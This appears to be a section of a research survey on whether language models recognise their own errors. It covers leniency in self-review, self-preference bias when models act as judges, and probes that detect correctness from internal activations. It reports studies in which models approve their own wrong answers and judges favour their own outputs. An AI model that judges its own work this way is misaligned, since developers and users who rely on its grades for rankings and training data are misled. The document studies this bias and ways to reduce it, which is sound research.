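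Gemma was much more likely to change its visible answer when that answer was wrong. In a test that asked which of two numbers is even, it switched 74.5% of the time when the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, and 8.8% of the time when they left its own correct answer in place. However, most of these experiments measure how readily a model changes its answer, and keeping an answer is a mistake only when the answer is wrong.

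### What a fresh conversation changes

If leniency depends on where the text appears, a user can avoid it by copying the answer into a new session. The direct evidence that this finds more errors is weak. Song (2026, *Cross-Context Review*) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, and had the same model review them. The score combined the share of planted errors the model found with the share of its reports that were right. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is too close to 28.6% to establish a difference.

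The first version of that paper reported a significant advantage over a single review, but it disappeared when Song excluded one run whose records might not have been the model's unedited output. The study therefore supports starting a new session for a second review, but not the broader claim that models review their work badly in the session that produced it.

A separate check can also help for reasons unrelated to leniency. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a checker can compare conflicting attempts, concentrate on one claim, or look up a source that the attempts left out. It may also follow human-written procedures. This way, the same model can find errors that it missed while writing, although the sources and procedures bring in outside information.

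### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors let an experimenter control what is wrong, but a model may catch them much more easily than its own errors. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4-by-4 sudokus. The researchers trained each model on solutions in which a planted error was followed by a statement that it was wrong and then by the correct step. They then gave each model unfinished solutions that ended in either a planted error or an error that a version of the same model had made naturally.

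| Model and task | Recognised planted errors | Recognised natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The planted errors themselves were fairly realistic. When the researchers sampled 10,000 planted errors for each of 100 natural multiplication errors, the samples included the exact natural error at least 95% of the time. The two kinds of error differed in where they occurred. A planted error can replace a step that the model would have got right, so the model can detect the conflict. A natural error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong, and repeating the calculation may give the same result. Even when Qwen2.5 recognised a natural multiplication error, it often failed to correct it. In a quarter of its failures to correct such errors, it repeated the same wrong step.

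This matters for the 64.5% blind spot, which Tsui measured mostly on errors the tested models hadn't made. In a further test on models' own uncorrected errors, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% when the errors appeared in the user's message, as if someone else had made them. Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors a model knows enough to catch, since a better prompt might reveal more. Still, missing knowledge or a repeated misconception explains the roughly nine in ten errors they missed better than leniency does.

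Planted text can also make leniency look smaller than it is, if the model doesn't treat the text as its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some models were more likely to claim authorship of successful software repairs than of failed ones. It also reports that one testing program left formatting traces in stored messages, which could affect whether a model recognised a message as its own. A model may therefore not treat planted mistakes as its own, even when the experiment presents them that way.

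### Misconceptions that survive a fresh context

The clearest evidence of repeated misconceptions comes from questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written each one. After adjusting for how permissive each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, all six were more likely to accept their own errors. The odds were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for comparable errors by other models. A judge that accepted 50% of comparable errors by other models would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

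Leniency based on the author's name or the position of the text can't explain this result, and general ignorance would have made the judges miss other models' errors as often as their own. The models may have recognised their own style, but a simpler explanation is that whatever made an answer seem right to a model when writing it also made it seem right when checking it. The model need not firmly believe the answer, because it may still guess the same way each time when it doesn't know.

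Step-by-step checks of mathematics are harder to interpret. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected a smaller share of wrong steps in its own solutions than in solutions by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But all three models caught Claude's errors more easily, so the difficulty of the errors also affected the comparison.

A model that writes its own tests can repeat a misconception in them. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed attempts to write engineering simulations. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the calculations used to check it shared an untested assumption or error. Kimi K3, for example, misinterpreted a material property both in its program and in the results it expected from its tests. The program ran and passed, but the tests provided little independent evidence that it was correct.

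### Whether another model makes the same mistakes

A model can catch another model's misconception only if it doesn't share it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On one set of four-option questions, models agreed substantially more often than the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make accurate models appear to share an error.

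*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Models can give the same wrong answer without sharing a belief. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from differences in overall skill, was a preference for particular answer letters. That pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Measuring only how often two models' wrong answers match leaves out how often the models fail on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for both by measuring how often two models give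 the same wrong answer, out of the cases in which at least one is wrong.

To see why both matter, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and the second checks the first by solving the questions itself. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the second would repeat about 7% of the first one's mistakes. If the second instead failed on half of the questions the first got wrong, and chose the same wrong option in 87% of those cases, it would repeat about 44%. It would still catch more than half of the mistakes, which could be a large improvement over a model that repeats nearly all its own mistakes.

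An outside reviewer must also avoid rejecting right answers. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) had a model answer questions and revise any answer that a reviewer rejected. When the model reviewed itself, it caught a larger share of errors than any other reviewer but also rejected 35% of its right answers, and accuracy didn't rise significantly. A reviewer from another model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. Its rejections led to a repair 43% of the time, compared with 15% for self-review. In this set-up, the model was too strict with its own answers. The paper attributes the other reviewer's more accurate rejections to its capability, so the gain doesn't show that an equally capable model from another family would do better than self-review.

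## Experiments on whether models favour their own outputs as judges

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers often use a language model to grade other models' replies. They use the grades to rank models and to select training data. Sometimes the judge is also one of the models being ranked. If it overrates its own replies, it ranks higher than it should, and a model trained on its grades may copy its tendencies.

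Most of the experiments below show a judge two unsigned replies to the same prompt and ask which is better, though a judge can also mark replies one at a time. The judge's choice can depend on which reply comes first. When Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, swapped the order of two news summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and a small Llama 2 model 89%. Researchers therefore usually ask for each verdict twice, once in each order, and either average the judge's probabilities or treat a disagreement as a tie.

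### Deserved and undeserved wins

A judge that prefers its own reply is not biased if that reply is better. Suppose a judge picks its own reply in 70 of 100 pairs, and its reply was better in 65 according to independent labels. The excess is only 5 pairs, but the judge can have made many more than 5 mistakes, as the two judges in this table show.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks itself in the 65 pairs it deserved to win | 65 (100%) | 50 (77%) |
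| Picks itself in the 35 pairs it deserved to lose | 5 (14%) | 20 (57%) |
| Picks itself in total | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong verdicts | 5 | 35 |

The excess equals the judge's undeserved wins minus the deserved wins it gave to its opponent, which for judge B is 20 − 15 = 5. Because the two kinds of error cancel in this figure, researchers have to count them separately. Even judge B's 57% is weak evidence of favouritism, since a judge choosing at random would pick itself in half of the pairs it deserved to lose.

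### Recognising one's own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also include human-written summaries. Each model compared its own summaries with those by the other models and by people. One prompt asked which summary it preferred, and another asked which one it had written. For both prompts, the score was the average probability the model gave to its own summary.

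All three models preferred their own summaries to the human ones. When two models judged the same pairs, the scores they gave their own summaries added up to more than 1. If they had agreed about quality, the scores would have added up to 1, so for some articles both models must have preferred their own summaries. The researchers had no independent ratings to show which model was right.

GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones. When given a single summary and asked whether it was the author, GPT-4 nearly always answered no, even when it was.

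The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from 500 articles to pick out their own. Their recognition accuracy rose above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with it. The same happened when the models were trained on one news collection and tested on the other. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, or to answer "1" every time or at random. In these copies, recognition and self-preference followed the same linear relationship.

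The correlation is consistent with recognition causing preference but doesn't establish it, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. They ruled out one alternative, that training had improved the models' summaries, since judges slightly preferred the summaries written before training. But both prompts showed an article and two summaries and asked for "1" or "2", so a model that had learned from hundreds of examples to answer with its own summary might keep doing so when the question changed. Training also made the models more confident, which could have exaggerated a weak link between the two scores. In either case, the result would reveal little about why an ordinary model prefers its own text.

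Some evidence comes from models without this training. GPT-3.5 was more likely to prefer its own summary of an article when it was more confident that it had written that summary. In another test, the prompt named the author of each summary but sometimes swapped the names. When the names were swapped on XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary falsely labelled as their own, but the labels had no clear effect with the other collection or on Llama 2. A judge's belief about authorship can therefore affect its verdict in some settings. It's less clear whether a judge forms such a belief when it isn't told who wrote each summary.

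### Picking the best answer instead of one's own

A model asked which answer it wrote may instead pick the answer it rates best. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found this pattern in a test modelled on the security questions banks ask customers. Ten models each wrote questions whose answers should help them recognise themselves, such as a request to invent an entity with three unusual powers. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its maker, then showed each model a question with two, three or five answers and asked it to pick the one it had written.

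A model that could not recognise its own answers and had no other preference would be right half the time when choosing between two. Some models did much better and others much worse. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. The models largely agreed about whose answers to pick, and the resulting order resembled public rankings of ability, except for GPT-4's position. The results were similar when the models were asked which answer they preferred instead of which they had written.

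This offers another explanation for the results on summaries. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models, so it could have identified many of its own summaries by picking the better one. Llama 2 would fail against the two stronger models because it would pick their summaries over its own. Recognition and preference would then correlate because both prompts measured preference. But picking the better summary can't explain the 90% accuracy after training, which shows that the summaries contained clues to their authorship that a model could learn to use.

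Davidson, Surkov and colleagues also found individual questions on which some models identified their own answers more than 90% of the time, often because of an unusual opening, a refusal or distinctive formatting. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may recognise their own answers more reliably.

### A preference for familiar text

A judge might also favour text that resembles what it would write, whoever wrote it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* using perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. A perplexity of 4 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as guessing among four equally likely options. A model usually assigns low perplexity to its own writing.

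The researchers first measured how far eight models favoured themselves, using conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. Their measure is

P(judge picks itself | people preferred its reply) − P(judge picks the other | people preferred the other)

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other reply. The difference gave it a score of 0.52, the highest of the eight models, where an unbiased judge would score zero. Two other models had clear positive scores, and three had negative scores because they tended to underrate their own replies.

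GPT-4's score may overstate its bias, because people sometimes vote for the worse reply. If GPT-4's reply were better in 95% of pairs and people picked the worse reply 10% of the time, GPT-4 would win 86% of the votes, close to the 88% it won in this data. Its reply would still be the better one in about 68% of the pairs it lost. A perfect judge would pick GPT-4's reply in all of those cases, and so would favour it in more of its defeats than GPT-4 did as judge (57.5%).

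Wataoka and colleagues used perplexity to measure how familiar a reply was to the judge, and grouped pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity. Most judges preferred the reply with lower perplexity, and four of the six models did so more strongly than people did. They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own reply from those that didn't. At a given difference in perplexity, four of the six judges treated their own replies about the same as other models'. This suggests that authorship had little effect beyond making the text familiar.

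The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest apparent bias, but other evidence suggests that it may have applied its own standards of style. When a user asked for a list of "the blue items", GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 listed blue things straight away. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the direct list, but GPT-4 preferred its own reply. A judge trained to add such explanations may reward them in anyone's reply. Developers who want verdicts that match users' tastes would still need to correct this preference, even though the judge isn't favouring replies because they are its own.

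### Separating justified from harmful preference

On tasks with checkable answers, researchers can determine which reply is better without asking people for their opinions. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven other models. The tasks were competition mathematics, multiple-choice general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programs. To measure whether a preference was justified, they used only pairs with one right and one wrong answer.

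Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges and picked their own answers more often. In mathematics, when the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own answer, it was right 96.6% of the time. However, a model can score high on this measure without judging well, because one that always picked its own answer would score 95% if that answer was the right one in 95% of the pairs.

When the judge's own answer was wrong, the largest Qwen2.5 model still preferred it 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on general knowledge. Stronger models were generally more likely to prefer their own wrong answers, although their answers were wrong less often. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference. Some of it may come from the repeated misconceptions described in the previous section.

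For tasks without a single right answer, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used three models that were not being compared to provide labels. They measured bias as the share of pairs a judge awarded itself minus the share these three models awarded it. In one comparison, the largest Qwen2.5 model gave itself 52.3% of the wins, its opponent, Llama-3.1-70B, gave it 50.0%, and the three outside models gave it 54.5%. By this measure, the Qwen model slightly underrated its own replies, although comparing its figure only with its opponent's would suggest that it favoured itself.

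The outsiders' labels are an imperfect standard, since they matched human choices in 74 of 100 pairs. The overall win rates were close, at 66% from the outsiders and 63% from people. An excess of one or two points could therefore come from errors in the labels.

*Beyond the Surface* also reports less bias in larger models. With Llama-3.1-70B as the opponent, the excess was 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. This seems to contradict Chen, Wei and colleagues, but the two papers measure different things. A small model should lose most of its pairs against a strong opponent, so it can get a large excess by choosing at random. If it should win 8% of pairs but picked its own output in half of them, its excess would be 42 points without any favouritism. A large model should lose fewer pairs, so its excess can be small even if it picks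 its own output in most pairs.

### Comparing with another model's inferior answer

To distinguish favouritism from poor judgement, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control. They start with a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer:

1. The judge compares its own inferior answer with the reference, and the researchers record the probability that it picks its own.
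2. The researchers find an answer by another model that was also worse than the reference.
3. The judge compares that answer with the reference, and the researchers record the probability that it picks the inferior answer.
4. They subtract the second probability from the first.

For example, a judge may pick its own wrong answer 50% of the time because the question is hard. If it also picks another model's wrong answer 45% of the time, favouritism could account for only 5 percentage points. The researchers applied this control to the set-ups of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and both groups led by Chen. The table gives some of their results.

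| Judge and task | Picks its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, following instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, following instructions | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 28.3% | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, general knowledge | 43.2% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 |
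| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The smallest Qwen2.5 model, which had an excess of 41.7 points in *Beyond the Surface*, seems to have been choosing almost at random. Across their tests, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to poor judging and 10.4% to a preference for the judge's own answers. About half of the combinations of judge and task no longer showed a statistically significant bias.

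In the Qwen2.5 models, the excess generally rose with size, which the average does not show. On general knowledge, it rose steadily from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 for the 72-billion-parameter one. On following instructions, it was slightly below zero for the three smallest models and rose to 11.9 for the largest one tested. Chen, Wei and colleagues' finding that stronger models have a greater preference for their own wrong answers therefore partly holds after the control. However, strong models make few mistakes, so some of the estimates rest on little data, such as the 20-point excess in mathematics, which comes from only 20 examples.

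The control also changes which judges look most biased. The largest Qwen2.5 model had one of the lower rates of picking its own faulty programs before the control was applied, but the largest excess of the 11 judges afterwards. A developer relying on the uncorrected rates might have chosen it as one of the fairer judges of code.

The results for summaries are harder to interpret. GPT-4 picked its own inferior summaries much less often than other models' inferior summaries, which casts doubt on whether it favoured its own in the original experiment. But the control only ensures that both summaries were worse than the same reference, and one could still be much worse than the other. The other summaries in GPT-4's test came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, so they may have been better than GPT-4's. This result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 underrates its own summaries.

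The remaining excess could come from recognition, familiarity or a shared misconception. Roytburg and colleagues tested for a shared misconception by using only answers from other models that had reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, general knowledge and code, an excess of 7.9 points remained for Qwen2.5-72B and 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B. These judges therefore preferred their own arguments even over other arguments for the same wrong conclusion. The test can't show whether they recognised the arguments as theirs or just found them familiar.

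### Judges that reason first

Writing out reasoning before a verdict might help a judge recognize that its own answer is wrong. Chen, Wei and colleagues report that a long chain of thought reduces harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison with their control for five judges on three tasks, prompting ordinary models to reason step by step.

With reasoning, the excess was lower in 11 of the 15 cases. For Llama-3.3-70B on general knowledge, it fell from 23.3 points to 9.7. But in mathematics it was higher for three of the five judges, including a Qwen2.5 model for which it rose from −2.8 to 18.4. The two versions used different numbers of examples, so reasoning may not account for all of the difference. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the evidence for reasoning as a remedy is limited.

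*Beyond the Surface* compared two models trained to reason at length with an ordinary model of the same size, all derived from Qwen2.5-32B. Each model judged its own replies against those of Llama-3.1-70B.

| Judge | Wins according to outside judges | Wins according to itself | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary) | 60.2% | 62.8% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 49.0% | 53.8% | 4.8 |
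| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 92.4% | 93.0% | 0.6 |

These results don't show that reasoning training makes a judge fairer. With about 500 pairs for each judge, differences of a few points could be chance. QwQ's excess also couldn't have exceeded 7.6 points, because it deserved to win nearly every pair. Both reasoning models are from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The experiment on GPT-5's software patches in the previous section suggests that reasoning training doesn't remove every form of leniency, though it tested ratings of single patches rather than choices between two.

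### Ways to reduce the bias

If a judge favours its own replies because their style is familiar, rewriting both replies in the same style should reduce that preference. *Beyond the Surface* tested this by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them to be more attractive or more humorous. With the attractive style, the excess fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base model Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. With the humorous style, it fell from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rewriting takes extra computing and can hide differences that users care about, such as one reply being clear and the other rambling.

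In the same paper, a Llama model and a Qwen model trained on identical conversations had excesses of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 points for the versions their makers had trained separately. This is further evidence that familiarity matters, but it's of little practical use to someone comparing finished products from different companies.

A more direct approach is to change the judge's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) added a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers, to the activations to push the judge away from biased verdicts. They calculated the vector in two ways. In one, they subtracted the average activations during biased verdicts from the average during unbiased ones. In the other, they adjusted the vector until it produced the verdicts they wanted on a few examples.

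The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other models supplied the correct verdicts. The table shows how often each method reversed the judge's original choice when the prompt didn't reveal who wrote the summaries. The last row shows the results of ordinary further training on examples of good and bad verdicts.

| Method | Unjustified choices of itself reversed | Correct choices of the other summary reversed | Justified choices of itself reversed |
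|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, averaged activations | 97% | 23% | 87% |
| Steering, adjusted vector | 97% | 50% | 47% |
| Further training | 49% | 8% | 11% |

A good method would reverse only the judge's unjustified choices of its own summary. The averaged vector comes close to making the judge always pick the other summary, which would reverse every justified choice of its own as well. Suppose that, in 100 pairs, the judge picks its own summary justifiably 50 times and unjustifiably 20 times, and correctly picks the other summary 30 times. It is right in 80 pairs. The adjusted vector would correct about 19 verdicts but make about 39 correct ones wrong, leaving only about 61 right. Further training would correct about 10 and make about 8 wrong, leaving about 82 right.

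Steering removes the measured bias but makes this judge much less accurate. The training result may be too optimistic because the researchers trained the judge on examples of all three kinds. A simpler remedy, warning the judge about self-preference in its prompt, corrected none of its unjustified choices.

A developer can also use several judges. Wataoka and colleagues suggest a panel that gives less weight to a judge's verdict on text that is familiar to it, though they didn't test one. If three judges decide by majority and one of them is judging its own output, that judge's vote matters only when the other two disagree. But a panel costs more, and it can't correct a preference that all its members share.

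*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family of models for judging and never evaluating models from that family. Such a judge never scores its own outputs, but it may still favour text from models trained on similar data. Its preferences can also differ from those of users, so a developer would need to compare a sample of its judgments with people's choices.

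## Evidence from a model's internal states

A model that approves its own wrong answer may still compute something that distinguishes it from a right one. Researchers look for this in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each of its layers produces for each token. They can record these lists when a developer releases the model itself, as with Llama and Qwen, but most commercial services return only text.

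### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether an answer is right. To train one, researchers collect the model's answers, mark each one right or wrong using an answer key, and record the activations at a chosen layer and token. The probe is usually linear, which means it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the marks. The researchers then test the probe on new questions.

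Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A probe reads the model's internal activations before the model turns them into words, so it can find a distinction that is missing from the model's replies. Models learn to produce likely text, which doesn't require them to report everything they have computed. The probe also learns from hundreds or thousands of labeled examples, while a model asked to judge an answer usually gets only a prompt.

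But a probe trained on the marks can learn something other than correctness, such as how hard a question is. Like the judge in the opening section that only separated easy questions from hard ones, a probe that learned only difficulty could have a high AUROC but couldn't help anyone choose among answers to the same question. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) estimates a question's difficulty from activations before the model writes anything, so a probe could easily learn it.

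In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the signal is specific to a model by predicting its success from other models' activations. They used three models of similar size and read the activations at the end of each question. Over all the questions, another model's activations usually predicted a model's success about as well as its own did. The models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a sign that one would fail was also a sign that another would.

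On questions that only one of two models got right, probes trained on a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% in predicting its success on factual questions and none in mathematics. This suggests that activations carry some information about what the model remembers. The probes' input never included an answer, so they could only predict whether the model would succeed, not recognise a right answer.

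### Signals at the answer itself

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) read activations from the model's response as well as from the question. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal was strongest at "Hartford", the word that makes the response right or wrong. The table gives the AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct, one of their four models. Winobias tests whether stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns.

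| Method | Trivia | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, using P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Much of the signal was present before the model wrote anything, so that part can't depend on the answer it gave. The signal's increase at the exact answer suggests that the activations also reflect something about that answer. Asking the model was nearly useless on two of the three tasks.

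When probes trained on one kind of task were tested on another, they usually did little better than a method that used only the model's output probabilities. They transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several task-specific signals of truth instead of a universal one.

The researchers also drew 30 answers to each question and kept the one the probe rated highest. Because the probe was comparing answers to the same question, it couldn't succeed just by recognising easy questions. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, and by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model had shown no preference for the right answer. These large gains partly reflect how the researchers formed the groups. In one group, a single wrong answer made up at least half of each question's samples,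 so a majority vote was almost bound to fail.

### Right answers that a model never produces

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models contain factual knowledge that they don't express. They define a model's knowledge of an answer by how well it ranks candidates. For one question and one way of scoring answers,

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

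The score can come from the model's outputs or its internal states. The output-based scores were the probability of producing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The internal score came from a linear probe. The table shows how Google's Gemma-2-9B scored six answers to the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

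| Candidate | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. But its highest score is 0.465, so a 50% threshold would reject all six answers. A perfect K therefore shows that the probe can pick a right answer from a list, but not that it can detect whether the list contains one.

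The experiment tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a record label or an author. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if the model hadn't produced it. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model could answer. The training contrasted a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so the question's difficulty was of little use in telling them apart.

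The probe had a higher average K than every outward score for all three models and all four kinds of question. It beat the best outward score by 40% on average, by 57% for Gemma and by 14% for Llama. These figures are relative, so ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50% would count as a 40% gap. P(True) was always the best outward score, so asking for a verdict brought out knowledge that the models' answers didn't show, though less than the probe did.

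On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In some of these cases, amounting to 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the added right answer above every wrong one. The share was 7.2% when the model also had to give the right answer a probability below 1%. This is the most direct evidence that a model can hold the information needed to recognise an answer that it almost never gives.

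The probe might have favoured the added answers because they came from a database and may have looked different from the model's own, for instance by using a company's full name. However, a bias in the probe's training probably worked in the opposite direction. Its correct examples were the model's preferred answers and its incorrect ones came from more random sampling, so a probe that relied on this difference would have favoured answers the model was likely to generate, and the added answers were very unlikely.

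The finding has limited practical value so far. When the probe chose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 22.0% for majority voting and 13.3% for a random choice. At least one sample was right on 44.3% of questions, so the probe achieved about a third of the possible gain over a random choice. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the samples, but a system would need another source of candidates, such as a catalogue of manufacturers, to achieve this. The study doesn't show whether larger models have a similar gap, or whether one exists for answers that require reasoning.

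### Intermediate answers in a chain of thought

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait", and try another approach. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split chains of thought at such words and had another model mark each intermediate answer right or wrong. They then trained probes on the activations at the end of each piece. They used QwQ-32B and five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

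For the 8-billion-parameter Llama version on MATH, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84. The same probe reached 0.83 on school arithmetic but only 0.63 on logic puzzles. Before the model stated its next intermediate answer, a probe could also predict whether that answer would be right, though less accurately.

The researchers used the probe to end the Llama model's chain of thought early, submitting the first intermediate answer that scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 cut the text by about 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 cut it by 19% without changing accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe with similar amounts of text.

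Zhang, Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the models encode whether they are right but don't use this information efficiently. But a probe that detected only difficulty could also save text, by stopping the model early on easy problems and letting it continue on hard ones, without detecting whether any particular answer was right. The comparison with stopping after a fixed number of answers doesn't control for this. Comparing right and wrong intermediate answers to the same problem would be a better test.

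In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) add that the models may have seen the MATH problems in training, so the probe could be detecting memorised answers. They also note that the early-stopping experiment limited each chain of thought to 10,000 tokens. When they ran a related model on harder AIME problems, 56.7% of its chains exceeded that limit.

### Stated judgements and probabilities

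A model's stated judgement can also differ from its output probabilities, which researchers can read without training a probe. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) showed this for grammar in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models on pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". They checked which sentence each model gave a higher probability, and also asked the model about the sentences using eight different prompts.

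Both methods were usually right, but they agreed only slightly more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. For example, two methods that are each right on 90% of pairs and make independent mistakes will agree on 82% of pairs. Cohen's kappa is 0 when agreement is at this chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. It was about 0.25 here, which in the example corresponds to agreement on about 86.5% of pairs.

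Each model's stated judgements also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. This suggests that a model asked about grammar doesn't base its answer on its own probabilities. The judge in Kalai and colleagues' theorem relies on those probabilities, so a model's probabilities could make a good judge even if the model gives different answers when asked.

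The probabilities were more accurate than stated judgements for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, but less accurate for larger ones. A disagreement between the two methods shows that they draw on different information, but it doesn't show that the model has the right answer internally and outputs a different one.

### Whether a readable signal counts as recognition

If a probe can detect an error that the model itself approves, the model arguably recognises the error in some sense. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, and its training questions didn't cover who makes the Volvo B58, so the relevant knowledge must have come from the model. But the probe needed an answer key, which is external feedback, to learn which activations to use, and the model itself may not use them.

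*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the narrower term "operational proto-introspection" for information in a model's activations that a probe can read and that indicates how a computation will end. A developer may need only this information to warn users about doubtful answers, but a model can correct itself unaided only if the information affects its behavior.

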